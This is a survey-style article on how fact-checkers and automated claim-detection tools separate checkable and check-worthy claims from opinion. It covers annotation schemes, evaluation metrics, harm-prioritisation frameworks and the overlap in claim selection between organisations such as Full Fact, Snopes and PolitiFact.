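# Check-worthiness: which claims can be fact-checked, which cannot, and how well automated tools tell them apart

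## What makes a claim checkable, and what makes it worth checking?

Fact-checkers establish whether public statements are true and publish their findings. Most of them work for dedicated organisations, such as PolitiFact in the United States and the charity Full Fact in Britain. About 210 such organisations were active in 2019, up from 44 in 2014, according to *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models* (Allein and Moens, 2020). *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) reports that a single check can take a professional several hours or days. Fact-checkers therefore have to choose which claims to check, and computer scientists have been building software to help them since the mid-2010s.

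Some harmful speech makes no claim that can be checked. In *When Hate Meets Facts*, Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026) illustrate what they call a non-factual statement with a post from a white-supremacist forum that urges readers to go on the offensive and "drive every race down into Mexico". The post calls for action but reports no event and cites no figure, so no document or expert could show it to be false. They compare it with a message claiming that 92% of abortion clinics are in Black communities. That message may do just as much harm, but a fact-checker can look up where the clinics are.

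### The stages of fact-checking

*Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018) divides a fact-checking organisation's work into four tasks: monitoring the media, detecting claims, checking them and publishing the result. Researchers who automate this work usually split checking into finding evidence and reaching a verdict, which makes five stages.

A PolitiFact check that Guo and colleagues reproduce shows how the stages fit together. Journalists followed the presidential debate of 29 September 2020 (monitoring) and picked out Donald Trump's remark that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs while Obama and Biden had brought back none (claim detection). They looked for employment figures (evidence search), which showed a gain of about 450,000 jobs under Trump before the pandemic and 916,000 under Obama and Biden from the start of the recovery from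 the Great Recession. The journalists rated the statement false (verdict) and posted the rating and their reasons on the website (publication).

Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2024), in *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking*, add a step between claim detection and the evidence search, in which fact-checkers or their software rank the detected claims by priority. Many research datasets merge this ranking with detection. Their annotators, who label example sentences for software to learn from, decide only whether each sentence deserves a check, so a single label covers both whether the sentence can be checked and whether it should be.

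### Claims, checkable claims and check-worthy claims

A claim is a statement that presents something as a fact about the world. For example, "the United States will co-host the next football World Cup" is a claim, while "this team is the best in the tournament" is an opinion. A claim is checkable when it is specific enough that evidence could in principle show it true or false. During the 2015 British election, the charity Full Fact used a similar definition, "an assertion about the world that can be checked", but found it insufficient. As its staff captured more claims, they listed types of claim, such as quantities, causes, laws and predictions, to keep their volunteers consistent.

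A claim is check-worthy if somebody judges it important enough to check. The most common wording of this criterion comes from ClaimBuster, a system that Naeemul Hassan and colleagues built for US presidential debates in 2015. Under that wording, a sentence is check-worthy if the general public would want to know whether it is true. A figure for the number of Americans with COVID-19 qualifies, unlike "water is wet".

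Under these definitions, every check-worthy claim is also checkable. Some researchers build this into their procedure. ClaimBuster's annotators sorted sentences into non-factual, factual but unimportant, and factual and check-worthy. Ocampo and colleagues adopted the same scheme, so the forum post could never count as check-worthy for them. However, according to *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2024), ClaimBuster came with no specific definition of "factual". *Overview of CheckThat! 2020* (Barrón-Cedeño, Elsayed and colleagues, 2020) describes a stricter procedure for labelling Arabic tweets for CheckThat!, a recurring research competition for fact-checking software. One annotator first removed every tweet that was off topic or made no factual claim that reliable sources could settle. Other annotators then judged the importance of the remaining tweets.

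Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic in Social Media*, used a similar filter in their questionnaire about pandemic tweets. Of the 504 tweets in their English sample, 199 contained no verifiable factual claim, so annotators skipped the question of whether a professional fact-checker should check them. Annotators still judged whether each of the 504 tweets was harmful to society.

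Other researchers do not require a claim to be checkable before they call it check-worthy. Hyben, Kula and colleagues (2026), in *MultiCW*, assembled more than 120,000 texts in 16 languages and counted a claim as check-worthy if it had any one of four properties: significance for public policy, health or safety; controversy; impact on opinion or behaviour; or an influential source. Their grounds for the opposite label are subjectivity, triviality, common knowledge and lack of impact (their example is a shop's closing time). An inflammatory opinion from a president therefore qualifies for both labels, and the written definition does not specify which to use.

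A third definition leaves out importance. *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021) defines a check-worthy claim as a checkable assertion about the world. When two experts applied this definition to the sentences from political speeches that a set of models had ranked highest, they found many more check-worthy sentences than the original labels contained. The original labels counted a remark that new unemployment claims were near a half-century low as check-worthy, but not a remark that the unemployment rate was the lowest in decades. Software trained on collections with different definitions learns different tasks, although the papers use the same name for them.

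Ni, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *AFaCTA*, looked for claims that are checkable but not worth checking, or the reverse, and found both among tweets from the 2021 CheckThat! competition. One tweet told Democrats and the media to stop using the coronavirus to "politicize things and scare people". Annotators had labelled it check-worthy, but Ni and colleagues argue that no objective evidence can verify an accusation about other people's intentions. Another tweet reported that Italy's prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, had announced a national lockdown. Anyone could confirm the announcement, but annotators had labelled the tweet not check-worthy. Together with two examples from Hyben and colleagues, these tweets cover all four combinations of the two properties.

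| | Checkable | Not checkable |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled check-worthy** | The COVID-19 vaccine alters your DNA (Hyben and colleagues) | Democrats and the media should stop using the coronavirus to scare people (Ni and colleagues) |
| **Labelled not check-worthy** | Italy's prime minister has announced a national lockdown (Ni and colleagues) | Chocolate ice cream is the best flavour (Hyben and colleagues) |

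Ni and colleagues call checkability and check-worthiness "perpendicular" because annotators need different information to judge each. An annotator can decide whether a sentence is checkable from the sentence and perhaps its neighbours, but deciding whether it is worth checking also requires facts from outside the text, such as who is speaking and what is currently in dispute. For example, a climate scientist may think the claim that human-induced climate change is an immediate and severe threat is too obvious to check, while a sceptic may want it checked at once. What is worth checking also changes quickly, so a model trained on the claims that mattered during the pandemic may miss the ones that matter in the next crisis. In earlier work at Full Fact, Konstantinovskiy and colleagues asked annotators only about checkability and left importance to the fact-checkers, pointing out that claims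 about the EU became much more important in Britain after the 2016 referendum.

Examples in all four cells show only that neither property guarantees the other, which is a weaker claim than independence. There is plenty of evidence that checkable claims are often not worth checking. Of Alam and colleagues' 305 English tweets with a verifiable claim, annotators thought 145 needed no professional fact-checker. The evidence for check-worthy statements that nobody can check is thinner, consisting of a handful of tweets and Ni and colleagues' reading of them. Nakov, Da San Martino and colleagues (2021), in *Overview of the CLEF-2021 CheckThat! Lab on Detecting Check-Worthy Claims*, explain that their annotators answered helper questions before choosing the final label, including whether the tweet contained a verifiable factual claim. Perhaps the annotators saw a checkable accusation in the tweet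 about Democrats where Ni and colleagues saw an opinion. In any case, a newsroom can do little with a statement it can't check, and Ni and colleagues agree that the aim of claim detection is to find claims that are both checkable and worth checking.

### Why some statements cannot be checked

A statement may be uncheckable because it asserts no fact. Examples include the forum post, questions, wishes and judgements of taste, such as "cubist art is beautiful" (from Guo and colleagues). More research would not make these statements checkable, although many opinions also contain a factual claim that can be checked.

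Another obstacle is vagueness, which varies by degree. In an example from Ni and colleagues, "Birmingham is small" gives a fact-checker nothing to look up. Adding "compared to London" gives them figures to find, but leaves it unclear whether to compare land area or population. Adding "in population size" makes the claim quick to check. Their test is whether the statement contains enough specific information to guide a fact-checker, and most disagreements between their two expert annotators were about this. After discussion, they classed a warning about "authoritarian and illiberal impulses" at home as hard to verify because the speaker named no events. They accepted as verifiable a promise that a state's roads would be "the envy of the nation" because roads can be compared between states, which seems a generous reading. A vague claim can sometimes be made checkable by asking the speaker for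 clarification and evidence, as staff at the American site FactCheck.org do.

Other statements are factual and precise, but the evidence needed to check them is unavailable. "I woke up at 7 am today" is either true or false, but nobody can find out which from public records. Full Fact's annotators put such personal experience in a separate category, which held about 3% of the sentences from political television on which most of them agreed. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2021 Shared Tasks on Fighting the COVID-19 Infodemic* (2021), however, describes a competition on pandemic tweets that accepted personal testimony as a way of verifying a claim. Predictions are also hard to classify, because the evidence does not exist yet. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues count them as claims, while the annotators of the Arabic tweets treated speculation about the future as non-factual.

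An annotator can usually tell from the wording that a statement asserts nothing or is too vague, but has to search to find out whether evidence exists, as Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga point out. Researchers working on claim detection therefore often ignore whether evidence exists and try to detect any assertion about the real world. As a result, fact-checkers will be unable to reach a verdict on some of the claims detected.

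### Precision, recall, F1 and annotator agreement

Researchers judge a claim-detection tool by comparing its choices with human labels. Suppose a debate transcript has 100 sentences, and people labeled 20 of them as checkable claims. A tool flags 25 sentences, including 15 of those 20.

- Precision is the share of flagged sentences that the tool rightly flagged: 15/25 = 0.60.
- Recall is the share of the real claims that the tool found: 15/20 = 0.75.
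- F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a tool cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything. Flagging all 100 sentences would give perfect recall but a precision of 0.20, and an F1 of only 0.33. Accuracy is a poor guide when claims are rare, because a tool that flagged nothing would be correct on 80 of the 100 sentences.

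Users differ in which kind of error matters more to them. Full Fact's fact-checkers did not want to miss important claims, so Konstantinovskiy and colleagues prioritized recall. On their data, a simple method based on word frequencies had a precision of 0.90 but a recall of 0.59, so it missed about two claims in five. Their own model had slightly lower precision (0.88) but higher recall (0.80), with an F1 of 0.83.

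All these scores are calculated as if the human labels were correct, so it matters how far people agree on them. Using the same numbers, suppose one annotator marks 20 of the 100 sentences as claims, another marks 25, and 15 sentences are on both lists. They agree on those 15 and on 70 non-claims, or 85% of the time. But two people who marked 20 and 25 sentences at random would agree about 65% of the time (0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75). Cohen's kappa is the annotators' agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57. A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha make a similar correction for larger groups of annotators. On a widely used scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial".

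Agreement on whether a claim is checkable varies widely between studies. In the pilot by Alam and colleagues, annotators agreed more, as one would expect, on whether a tweet contained a verifiable claim (kappa above 0.9) than on whether a fact-checker should verify it (about 0.8). The two experts working with Ni and colleagues agreed less on whether a text contained a checkable claim, reaching 0.69 for political speeches and 0.58 for tweets. Full Fact's volunteers reached an alpha of 0.53 when separating claims from non-claims, and 0.70 when only statements about quantities counted as claims. Training and discussion probably explain much of the gap, since the pilot's annotators met between rounds to discuss disagreements and adjust the guidelines, whereas Full Fact recruited 80 volunteers through its newsletter. Full Fact's team settled disagreements by majority vote, so a sentence on which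 five volunteers split three to two counted as much as a unanimous one when the team scored its model.

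## How do fact-checkers choose what to check?

On a typical day, British politicians give dozens of interviews, newspapers and websites publish thousands of articles, and people write millions of social media posts. Full Fact (2025) says its team can go through only a tiny fraction of this. Most fact-checking organisations are small. The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), an association based at the Poynter Institute in Florida, received answers from 141 organisations for its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026). About three-quarters had a budget of $500,000 or less in 2025, and 76% described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. Fact-checkers therefore leave most checkable claims unchecked, including many false ones.

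### What fact-checkers say about their choices

For *Misinformation as a harm* (2023), Sehat and colleagues interviewed 23 professional fact-checkers in 15 countries about how they set priorities. The fact-checkers typically chose claims case by case, without a fixed procedure. They gave the most weight to the harm a claim might do, and all 23 put physical harm first. By that standard, a rumour that could set off a lynching comes before a misquoted budget figure, even if the figure is easier to check.

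The interviewees thus largely agreed on the harm they were trying to prevent, but they had no common way to estimate it. Estimating harm means predicting it, so two fact-checkers who both put physical harm first can still disagree about whether a particular rumour will hurt anyone.

Besides harm, fact-checkers considered whether a claim could be checked. They told Sehat and colleagues that some claims and conspiracy theories cannot be, and that they avoid these as a waste of time. A newsroom may therefore pass over a message that its staff consider dangerous, and a hateful post that contains no factual claim is never a candidate. Sehat and colleagues called for tools that identify checkable claims or isolate the checkable parts of a message, such as a named ingredient in a post about a secret plot behind a vaccine. Researchers have built software for both tasks.

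Interviews are good evidence of what fact-checkers care about, but less so of what they do. Someone who puts physical harm first in an interview may still spend most of the week on politicians' statistics because the newsroom's readers expect them. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) write in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* that even the most diligent fact-checkers rely on ad hoc prioritization and so fail to catch potentially harmful claims before they spread, but they cite earlier research for this, so their remark adds little independent evidence.

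### The FABLE framework

Sehat and colleagues responded to the interviews with a set of questions about how much harm a message could do. They grouped the questions under five dimensions, whose initials spell FABLE. The rumour that a vaccine makes women infertile shows how a fact-checker might use them:

- Fragmentation is the damage a message does to trust between groups or in institutions. The rumour could deepen distrust of doctors, especially if it accuses them of trying to sterilise a minority.
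- Actionability is how readily people can act on the message. Here they only have to miss an appointment.
- Believability depends on the audience as well as the message. Few people can test the rumour for themselves, and a version that seems to come from a nurse may convince many of them.
- Likelihood of spread is how far the message is likely to travel. Worried parents may forward the rumour to friends as a precaution, even if they only half believe it.
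- Exploitativeness is how far a message takes advantage of people's vulnerabilities. This one plays on the fears of women who are pregnant or hope to be.

The rumour raises concern on all five questions, so most fact-checkers would put it near the top of their lists. But the answers depend on circumstances, and the same sentence is more urgent in a town where a school vaccination campaign starts next week than on a website with almost no readers. Fact-checkers have to estimate each answer, often within hours and with little information about who has seen the message.

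None of the five dimensions measures whether anyone can check the message. The infertility rumour is checkable because researchers can compare pregnancy rates among vaccinated and unvaccinated women. A message claiming that officials had sterilised people in secret and destroyed every trace of it could be just as believable, divisive and frightening, but a fact-checker would have far less evidence to examine.

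### How Full Fact selects claims

Full Fact set out its current criteria in a study with the University of Westminster, published in October 2026. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, list five kinds of claim that its staff consider checking:

- claims in current public debates, typically from leading politicians or large media outlets
- claims on subjects where false information could damage people's lives
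- claims with a wide audience, or the potential for one, that may need a quick rebuttal
- claims that would teach readers about a type of misinformation or a tactic behind it
- posts that Facebook and Instagram users have flagged and that are eligible for the fact-checking programme of Meta, which owns both platforms.

They cite "Spotting the harmful needles in the haystack" for this list. Peter Cunliffe-Jones, the founder of the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, and Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact wrote the article for Poynter in August 2025.

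In April 2025, Full Fact explained to readers how its staff choose between claims, a process it calls "not an exact science". An error by the prime minister on national radio will usually come before one by a local councillor on local radio. Staff also consider how wrong the claim is, whether they could get it corrected, whether they have covered the subject recently, and whether their checks cover the whole political spectrum.

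Some of these considerations have little to do with a claim's importance. British politicians and journalists often confuse the number of patients on National Health Service waiting lists with the number of cases, which is higher because one patient can be waiting for several treatments. Full Fact has seen this mistake well over 50 times. Its staff have already done the research, so they can usually challenge the next example with little effort, whereas an equally serious claim on an unfamiliar subject might take days.

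Funding may also influence what gets checked. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that Full Fact's selection leans towards claims circulating on Meta's platforms. Among organisations that answered the IFCN survey's question on revenue, grants replaced Meta as the largest source in 2025. If Meta's programme shrinks, the mix of published checks could change even if the mix of false claims does not.

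### How much harm could the selected claims do?

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues then examined the possible consequences of 112 items that Full Fact had already checked. The study, for the UK's AI Security Institute, covered fact checks and articles published between January 2025 and March 2026 that said AI might have made or altered the content. Such items made up 24% of Full Fact's checks in that period, so the results may not hold for the rest. Only 33 of the 112 articles said unequivocally that AI was involved, so the AI label is uncertain in many cases.

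To judge each item, Full Fact's staff used a model that Cunliffe-Jones had developed from 250 false or misleading claims. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, defines harm as an objectively verifiable injury to the interests of a person, a group or society, such as illness, violence or distorted public policy. A false belief does not count by itself, and neither does a brief moment of fear or anger. Earlier research must also show that similar claims have contributed to the harm in question before. The user then answers three questions in order:

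1. Would the claim, if believed, give people a substantively false understanding of the facts?
2. Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm?
3. Do those people have the means and the motivation to act on it, either now or after hearing similar claims repeatedly?

The number of people who must believe a false claim before it causes harm depends on the harm. Thousands of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory, which placed a paedophile ring in the cellar of a Washington pizza restaurant, but one believer was enough for an attack on the restaurant. A boycott that hurts a large company needs thousands of participants. A few harms require no belief at all, for instance when a false headline tempts people to click on a link that installs a computer virus.

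Of the 112 items, 46 could cause or contribute to a specific harm. One was a fake picture of masked men with axes at a Birmingham hospital, which fed hostility to migrants and drew more than 1.7 million views. Another was a fake news article that used the name of Martin Lewis, a well-known British financial expert, to promote a cryptocurrency trading platform. The other 66 had little or no potential to cause or contribute to such harm, for four reasons.

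| Why the potential for harm was small | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The claim was only narrowly inaccurate | 17 | A fake picture of Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro in US custody, when he really was in US custody |
| Acting on the claim would have no serious consequences | 19 | Fake pictures of the former prime minister Rishi Sunak in hospital, with no election approaching |
| Too few people believed it | 24 | A fake video of a cruise ship dumping sewage, which most commenters recognised as fake |
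| Believers lacked the means or motivation to act | 6 | A fake video of Hurricane Melissa, believed mostly by people outside its path |

A large audience was a poor guide to harm. Of the 22 items with at least a million views, more than half had little or no potential for a specific harm. The cruise ship video had more than 1.8 million views. By contrast, a fake video in which the Conservative MP George Freeman seemed to defect to another party had only about 2,000 views, but the false claim came up at Prime Minister's Questions in Parliament. Reach is one of Full Fact's criteria and probably one of the easiest to measure, so it may get more weight than it deserves.

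Full Fact may still have been right to check the 66 items. Some of its criteria serve other purposes, such as teaching readers to recognise a tactic. More importantly, staff knew things during the study that they had not known when they chose the items. The model's first question is how false a claim is, which a fact-checker often discovers only by checking it. The second depends on how the audience responds, which may take days to become clear. A model that sorts finished fact checks well may therefore do worse on new claims.

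The figure of 46 is also a judgement about potential harm, and Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues say that further research would have to establish whether any of the harms took place. Full Fact's staff were assessing their own organisation's work with a model that one of the study's authors had designed, although the team reviewed the findings to keep them consistent. Doctoral researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, who studied an earlier trial, thought the model could help focus resources on urgent claims, but warned that such complex judgements could lead to inconsistent findings. Cunliffe-Jones wants independent researchers to compare the model's predictions with what happens afterwards. Fact-checkers already make such predictions, and the model gives them a more orderly way to do so, but there is no proof yet that it makes the predictions better.

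### How often do organisations check the same claims?

Fact-checkers may not share a clear idea of what deserves checking, since two large American sites, Snopes and PolitiFact, mostly checked different claims. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared the two sites from January 2016 to August 2022. Snopes published 11,639 fact checks and PolitiFact 10,710, and about 6.5% of them matched. Of the claims Snopes checked, 749 had at least one counterpart at PolitiFact.

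Lee and colleagues used software to compare the words in each site's short summary of the claim. It gave more weight to rare words and counted two summaries as a match if they were similar enough. This method can miss the same claim in different words. It can also match claims that differ in a crucial detail, such as "five people died during the Capitol riot" and "only one person died that day". When Lee and colleagues reread the 228 matches with different ratings, they found 57 of this kind. Removing those would lower the overlap to just under 6%, while adding missed paraphrases would raise it. The exact overlap between the two sites is uncertain but probably low.

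The overlap may be low because the two organisations have different jobs, not because their editors disagree about what matters. Snopes started out investigating internet rumours and myths, while PolitiFact concentrates on politicians and other public figures. Even with the same remit, an editor might reasonably skip a claim that a competitor has already debunked and check a new one, in which case low overlap would be a sign of efficient division of labour.

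An overlap of 6.5% may be more than chance would produce. If both sites had picked their claims at random from the same pool of a million, PolitiFact's 10,710 claims would make up about 1% of the pool, so only about 1% of Snopes's claims would have a match. Nobody knows how large the pool really is, but if it is anywhere near that large, the 6.5% overlap suggests that the two sites share some sense of what is worth checking.

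Different remits can't explain everything, however. Lee and colleagues cite Lim (2018), who compared PolitiFact with The Washington Post's Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. Both organisations check politicians, and Lim matched the statements by hand, but only 10% had been checked by both. They could have chosen different statements partly to avoid duplicating each other's work. To separate that from disagreement about what to check, researchers would need to know which claims each newsroom considered and why it turned some down, but published articles don't include this information.

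The sites agreed much more closely on verdicts than on which claims to check. Of the 749 matched claims, 521 had identical ratings. Most of the differences in ratings came from rating scales, emphasis, timing or imperfect matches, and Lee and colleagues found only one real contradiction. It concerned whether Ben Carson, a Republican politician, had meant only immigrants when he wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose their citizenship. Claims that two newsrooms both choose may be unusually clear-cut, so this agreement might not extend to other claims.

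### Why past selections are a poor guide

Whether a claim appears in an archive of published fact checks depends on more than whether it deserved checking. Fact-checkers often drop an investigation that proves inconclusive or finds nothing wrong, which, as Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues point out, skews the archive towards false claims and definite verdicts. The skew also varies between organisations. Lee and colleagues found that 28.65% of Snopes's checks ended in "true" or "mostly true", compared with 10.95% of PolitiFact's. Readers who take the archives at face value might therefore conclude that politicians rarely make true claims.

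The news agenda also affects what fact-checkers choose. Lee and colleagues studied four fact-checkers. The three that cover the United States published the most around the 2020 presidential election, while the one in Australia had no such peak. A claim about voting machines in November 2020 was therefore more likely to be checked than an equally harmful claim about another subject in a quiet month, or the same claim in a country with few fact-checkers.

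The claims missing from the archive are even harder to interpret. An editor may have judged a claim trivial, or perhaps nobody noticed it, another organisation had already dealt with it, the staff ran out of time, or no evidence could be found. If a developer trains software on past selections and treats all other claims as unimportant, the software's choices will reflect these other reasons as well as the editors' judgement.

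### The case for leaving importance to editors

One response is to let software find checkable claims and leave people to decide which ones matter, as Konstantinovskiy and colleagues did in earlier work at Full Fact. *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (2024) supports this approach, describing check-worthiness as "multi-faceted, subjective, and even personal". If so, there is no single correct ranking for software to learn.

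Editors also weigh some factors that depend on what they have already published, such as novelty and political balance. Full Fact's staff, for example, ask whether they are checking claims from across the political spectrum. A program that scores one sentence at a time can't take past coverage into account. Even if it could, someone would have to decide how much weight to give balance relative to harm. Critics already accuse fact-checkers of choosing claims subjectively, but an editor can at least explain a choice and change course after a complaint.

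Editors have been choosing claims ad hoc, so they can overlook a dangerous rumour because it is in a language or on a platform that nobody in the newsroom follows. A harm score applied to every detected claim could bring some of these rumours to their attention.

Full Fact's software now combines the two approaches. According to a December 2025 newsletter from the International Fact-Checking Network, it can estimate a claim's potential harm from how wrong it is, how believable it sounds and how likely it is to make people act. This method builds on Cunliffe-Jones's research. Newsrooms can choose whether to use the ranking, and editors still decide what to work on first. But the ranking may largely determine what they check, because editors with little time are unlikely to read far down the list.

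## Where does opinion end and factual claim begin?

Someone has to recognise a claim before an editor or a program can rank it. Clinical trials can test "Hydroxychloroquine cures COVID". If a speaker puts "I believe" in front of it, some researchers classify it as opinion and discard it, although a listener may take the drug either way. Political speech often mixes opinion with factual claims like this. To handle such mixtures, Full Fact listed types of claim, while Ni and colleagues wrote a single rule. Both teams measured how consistently people could apply their definitions.

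### Full Fact's seven categories

Konstantinovskiy and colleagues published their scheme in 2018 and revised the paper in 2020. They first asked volunteers to accept or reject each sentence, using labels such as "explicit", "implicit" and "trivial". They dropped this approach because volunteers had to make political judgements to apply the labels. One volunteer could see "The NHS is there for everyone" as trivial, while another could see it as a legal claim. They then drew up seven categories of claim from Full Fact's own fact checks, which mostly covered statistics. They expected that having to name the type of claim would make volunteers think harder and rely less on personal bias.

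The 80 volunteers produced 28,100 annotations of 6,304 sentences, taken from the subtitles of 14 episodes of four British political television shows. Each sentence went to up to five volunteers, who also saw the two sentences before it for context. The shares in the table are based on the 4,080 sentences for which a majority chose the same category. The last two columns show two ways of merging the seven categories into claims and non-claims.

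| Category | Example | Share | Narrow merger | Broad merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a claim | "Give it all to them, I really don't mind" | 54.8% | Non-claim | Non-claim |
| Other type of claim | "She just lost a parliamentary vote" | 23.3% | Non-claim | Non-claim |
| Quantity in the past or present | "1 in 4 people wait longer than 6 weeks to see a doctor" | 9.9% | Claim | Claim |
| Prediction | "The IFS says that school funding will have fallen by 5% by 2019" | 4.4% | Left out | Claim |
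| Personal experience | "I can't save for a deposit" | 3.0% | Left out | Non-claim |
| Correlation or causation | "Tetanus vaccine causes infertility" | 2.6% | Non-claim | Claim |
| Laws or rules of operation | A limit on how many children one adult may look after | 1.9% | Non-claim | Claim |

The volunteers' agreement across all seven categories was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46. Of the roughly 1,700 disagreements, 668 were between "other type of claim" and "not a claim". Remarks such as "It was a close call" could fit either category.

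Agreement rose to 0.70 with the narrow merger and 0.53 with the broad one. Both mergers put "other type of claim" and "not a claim" on the same side, so the most common disagreement, which was between those two labels, no longer counts. Agreement is higher with the narrow merger because people can easily spot a number. About 190 disagreements cross its line between claim and non-claim, compared with about 750 for the broad merger.

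The volunteers would have agreed more under the narrow merger, but on an easier and less useful question. The team chose the broad merger because Full Fact's fact-checkers cared about recall. Software trained on the narrow labels would learn to ignore "Tetanus vaccine causes infertility". The narrow merger also leaves out predictions and personal experience, which come up in any real broadcast.

The broad merger excludes some claims that can be checked. It counts "The Brexit secretary said he would guarantee free movement of bankers" as a non-claim, although a recording or transcript could settle whether he said it. Judging by a sample of 160 sentences from the "other" category, quotes, policy positions, voting records and statements about public opinion make up about 11% of all the sentences, compared with 19% for the four categories that count as claims. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues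 excluded the "other" category partly because volunteers disagreed about it and partly because Full Fact seldom writes about such claims. The second reason brings editorial importance back into a scheme meant to exclude it. The classifier they trained on these labels therefore learned to find the kinds of claim that Full Fact checks, which are only some of the checkable ones.

### The specificity rule

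Ni and colleagues test whether a statement is specific enough to guide a fact-checker, and they apply this test to opinions too. An opinion counts as checkable if it explicitly presents a checkable fact, one that follows directly from the wording. A governor who thanks "my wife of 34 years, First Lady Rose Dunleavy" has stated her name and the length of the marriage. Someone who calls a pizza delicious has not explicitly stated that pizza is a food, so that fact does not make the opinion checkable.

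Annotators could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked whether a statement contained a checkable fact. If they chose "maybe", they then had to say whether it was closer to "yes" or "no". Two doctoral students familiar with research on claim detection labelled 816 sentences from American governors' speeches and 140 tweets about COVID-19 this way. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.69 on the speeches and 0.58 on the tweets.

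The gap in kappa between speeches and tweets may mean little. The final labels marked 114 of the 140 tweets (81%) and 521 of the 816 sentences (64%) as checkable. When most items belong to one class, two people are more likely to agree by chance, and kappa subtracts more to correct for this. If each student marked about as many items as checkable as the final labels did, the students agreed on about 86% of the sentences and 87% of the tweets.

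Under this rule, 64% of the sentences in the governors' speeches contained a checkable claim, compared with 17% of sentences on television under Full Fact's broad merger. Part of the difference comes from the material, since governors use these annual speeches to list their achievements, while television also includes interruptions and small talk. But the rule also counts quotes, pledges and facts mentioned in passing, such as the length of a marriage, as checkable. Few newsrooms would check most of these, so a tool built on the rule needs a good second filter for importance.

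### Hard cases

Taken literally, "I believe hydroxychloroquine cures COVID" reports the speaker's state of mind. Trials can show whether the drug works, so only the speaker's sincerity remains in question. Ni and colleagues criticise earlier work by Alam and colleagues for excluding all opinions, since a false claim can do harm with or without "I believe". Their approach works well here because removing those words leaves a complete factual claim. In other opinions, fact and judgement are harder to separate. When a governor speaks of "needed projects" such as widening a highway to six lanes, a fact-checker can confirm the roadworks but not the need. A "true" rating for the whole sentence would seem to endorse both. Software can try to extract the factual part, but Full Fact's volunteers had to choose one category for each sentence.

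Ni and colleagues also accept "MIT is one of the best universities in the world", because a fact-checker can consult university rankings and surveys, though these may not measure what makes a university good. "MIT is a good university" would be harder to check, and a version that names the ranking would be easier. Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, class "Democracy is the greatest form of government" as an opinion, although its grammar is almost the same as the MIT sentence's. This is probably because many people accept university rankings, flawed as they are, while there is no comparable yardstick for forms of government. An annotator therefore has to know what evidence exists, which makes the rule less objective than it looks.

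A claim can sometimes be checked even if its wording is vague. Mettler and Mondak treated the statement that ISIS lost "a significant portion" of its territory in 2017 as factual, though they conceded that it was borderline. The group had lost 95% of its territory by the end of that year, so the statement is true under almost any reading of "significant".

A fact-checker can examine the basis of a prediction but not its outcome. When someone on television said that, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies, school funding would have fallen by 5% by 2019, a fact-checker could find out whether the research institute had published that forecast and what it had assumed, but could not yet check the fall itself. Pledges are similar. Ni and colleagues accepted a governor's promise to "fully fund our rainy-day accounts" in the budget proposals. A fact-checker can read the proposals but cannot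 foresee what the legislature will do with them. The specificity rule requires only detail, so a precise forecast for 2050 meets it as easily as one for next week.

Full Fact excludes "I can't save for a deposit" because no public information could confirm it. A fact-checker could compare local wages, rents and house prices, but that would test whether people in a similar position can usually save, not whether this person can. Claims about personal experience can be specific without being checkable, as "I woke up at 7 am today" shows, so the specificity rule must also require that a fact-checker can get the evidence. Experiences shared by a whole group are often easier to check. Ni and colleagues accepted a governor's remark that recent years had been "especially trying for our medical professionals", since there are data on workloads and stress.

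One of Full Fact's volunteers asked how to label a rhetorical question about why unelected officials in Brussels should make rules against selling bananas in bunches of more than two or three. The team said to label a question as the claim it implicitly contains. A fact-checker can look up whether such a rule exists and who adopted it, but whether those officials should have that power is a political question. Ni and colleagues' rule applies less clearly here because it requires the fact to be explicit. The speaker takes the banana rule for granted without asserting it, so a strict annotator might reject a sentence that Full Fact would accept.

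Both teams treat causal claims as factual, but evidence settles some of them much better than others. Researchers can test a link between a vaccine and infertility fairly directly. "Grammar schools don't aid social mobility", another of Full Fact's examples, is harder to test. These schools choose their pupils by exam, so researchers would have to estimate how the same pupils would have done elsewhere. They would also have to choose a measure of mobility, such as income or occupation. A fact-checker can report what the studies found, but competent researchers might still disagree about the answer.

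### Do fact-checkers treat disputed judgements as facts?

Predictions and causes are central to a long dispute about fact-checking. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, accused fact-checkers of treating ambiguous political statements as simple facts. They objected, for example, that fact-checkers give a single rating to a statement containing several facts, and that they rate predictions before the event. Both practices, they argued, assume that facts are unambiguous and need no interpretation. On that assumption, there is no room for genuine political debate about the facts, and a politician whose account differs from the fact-checkers' can only be lying. They call this view a "naïve political epistemology".

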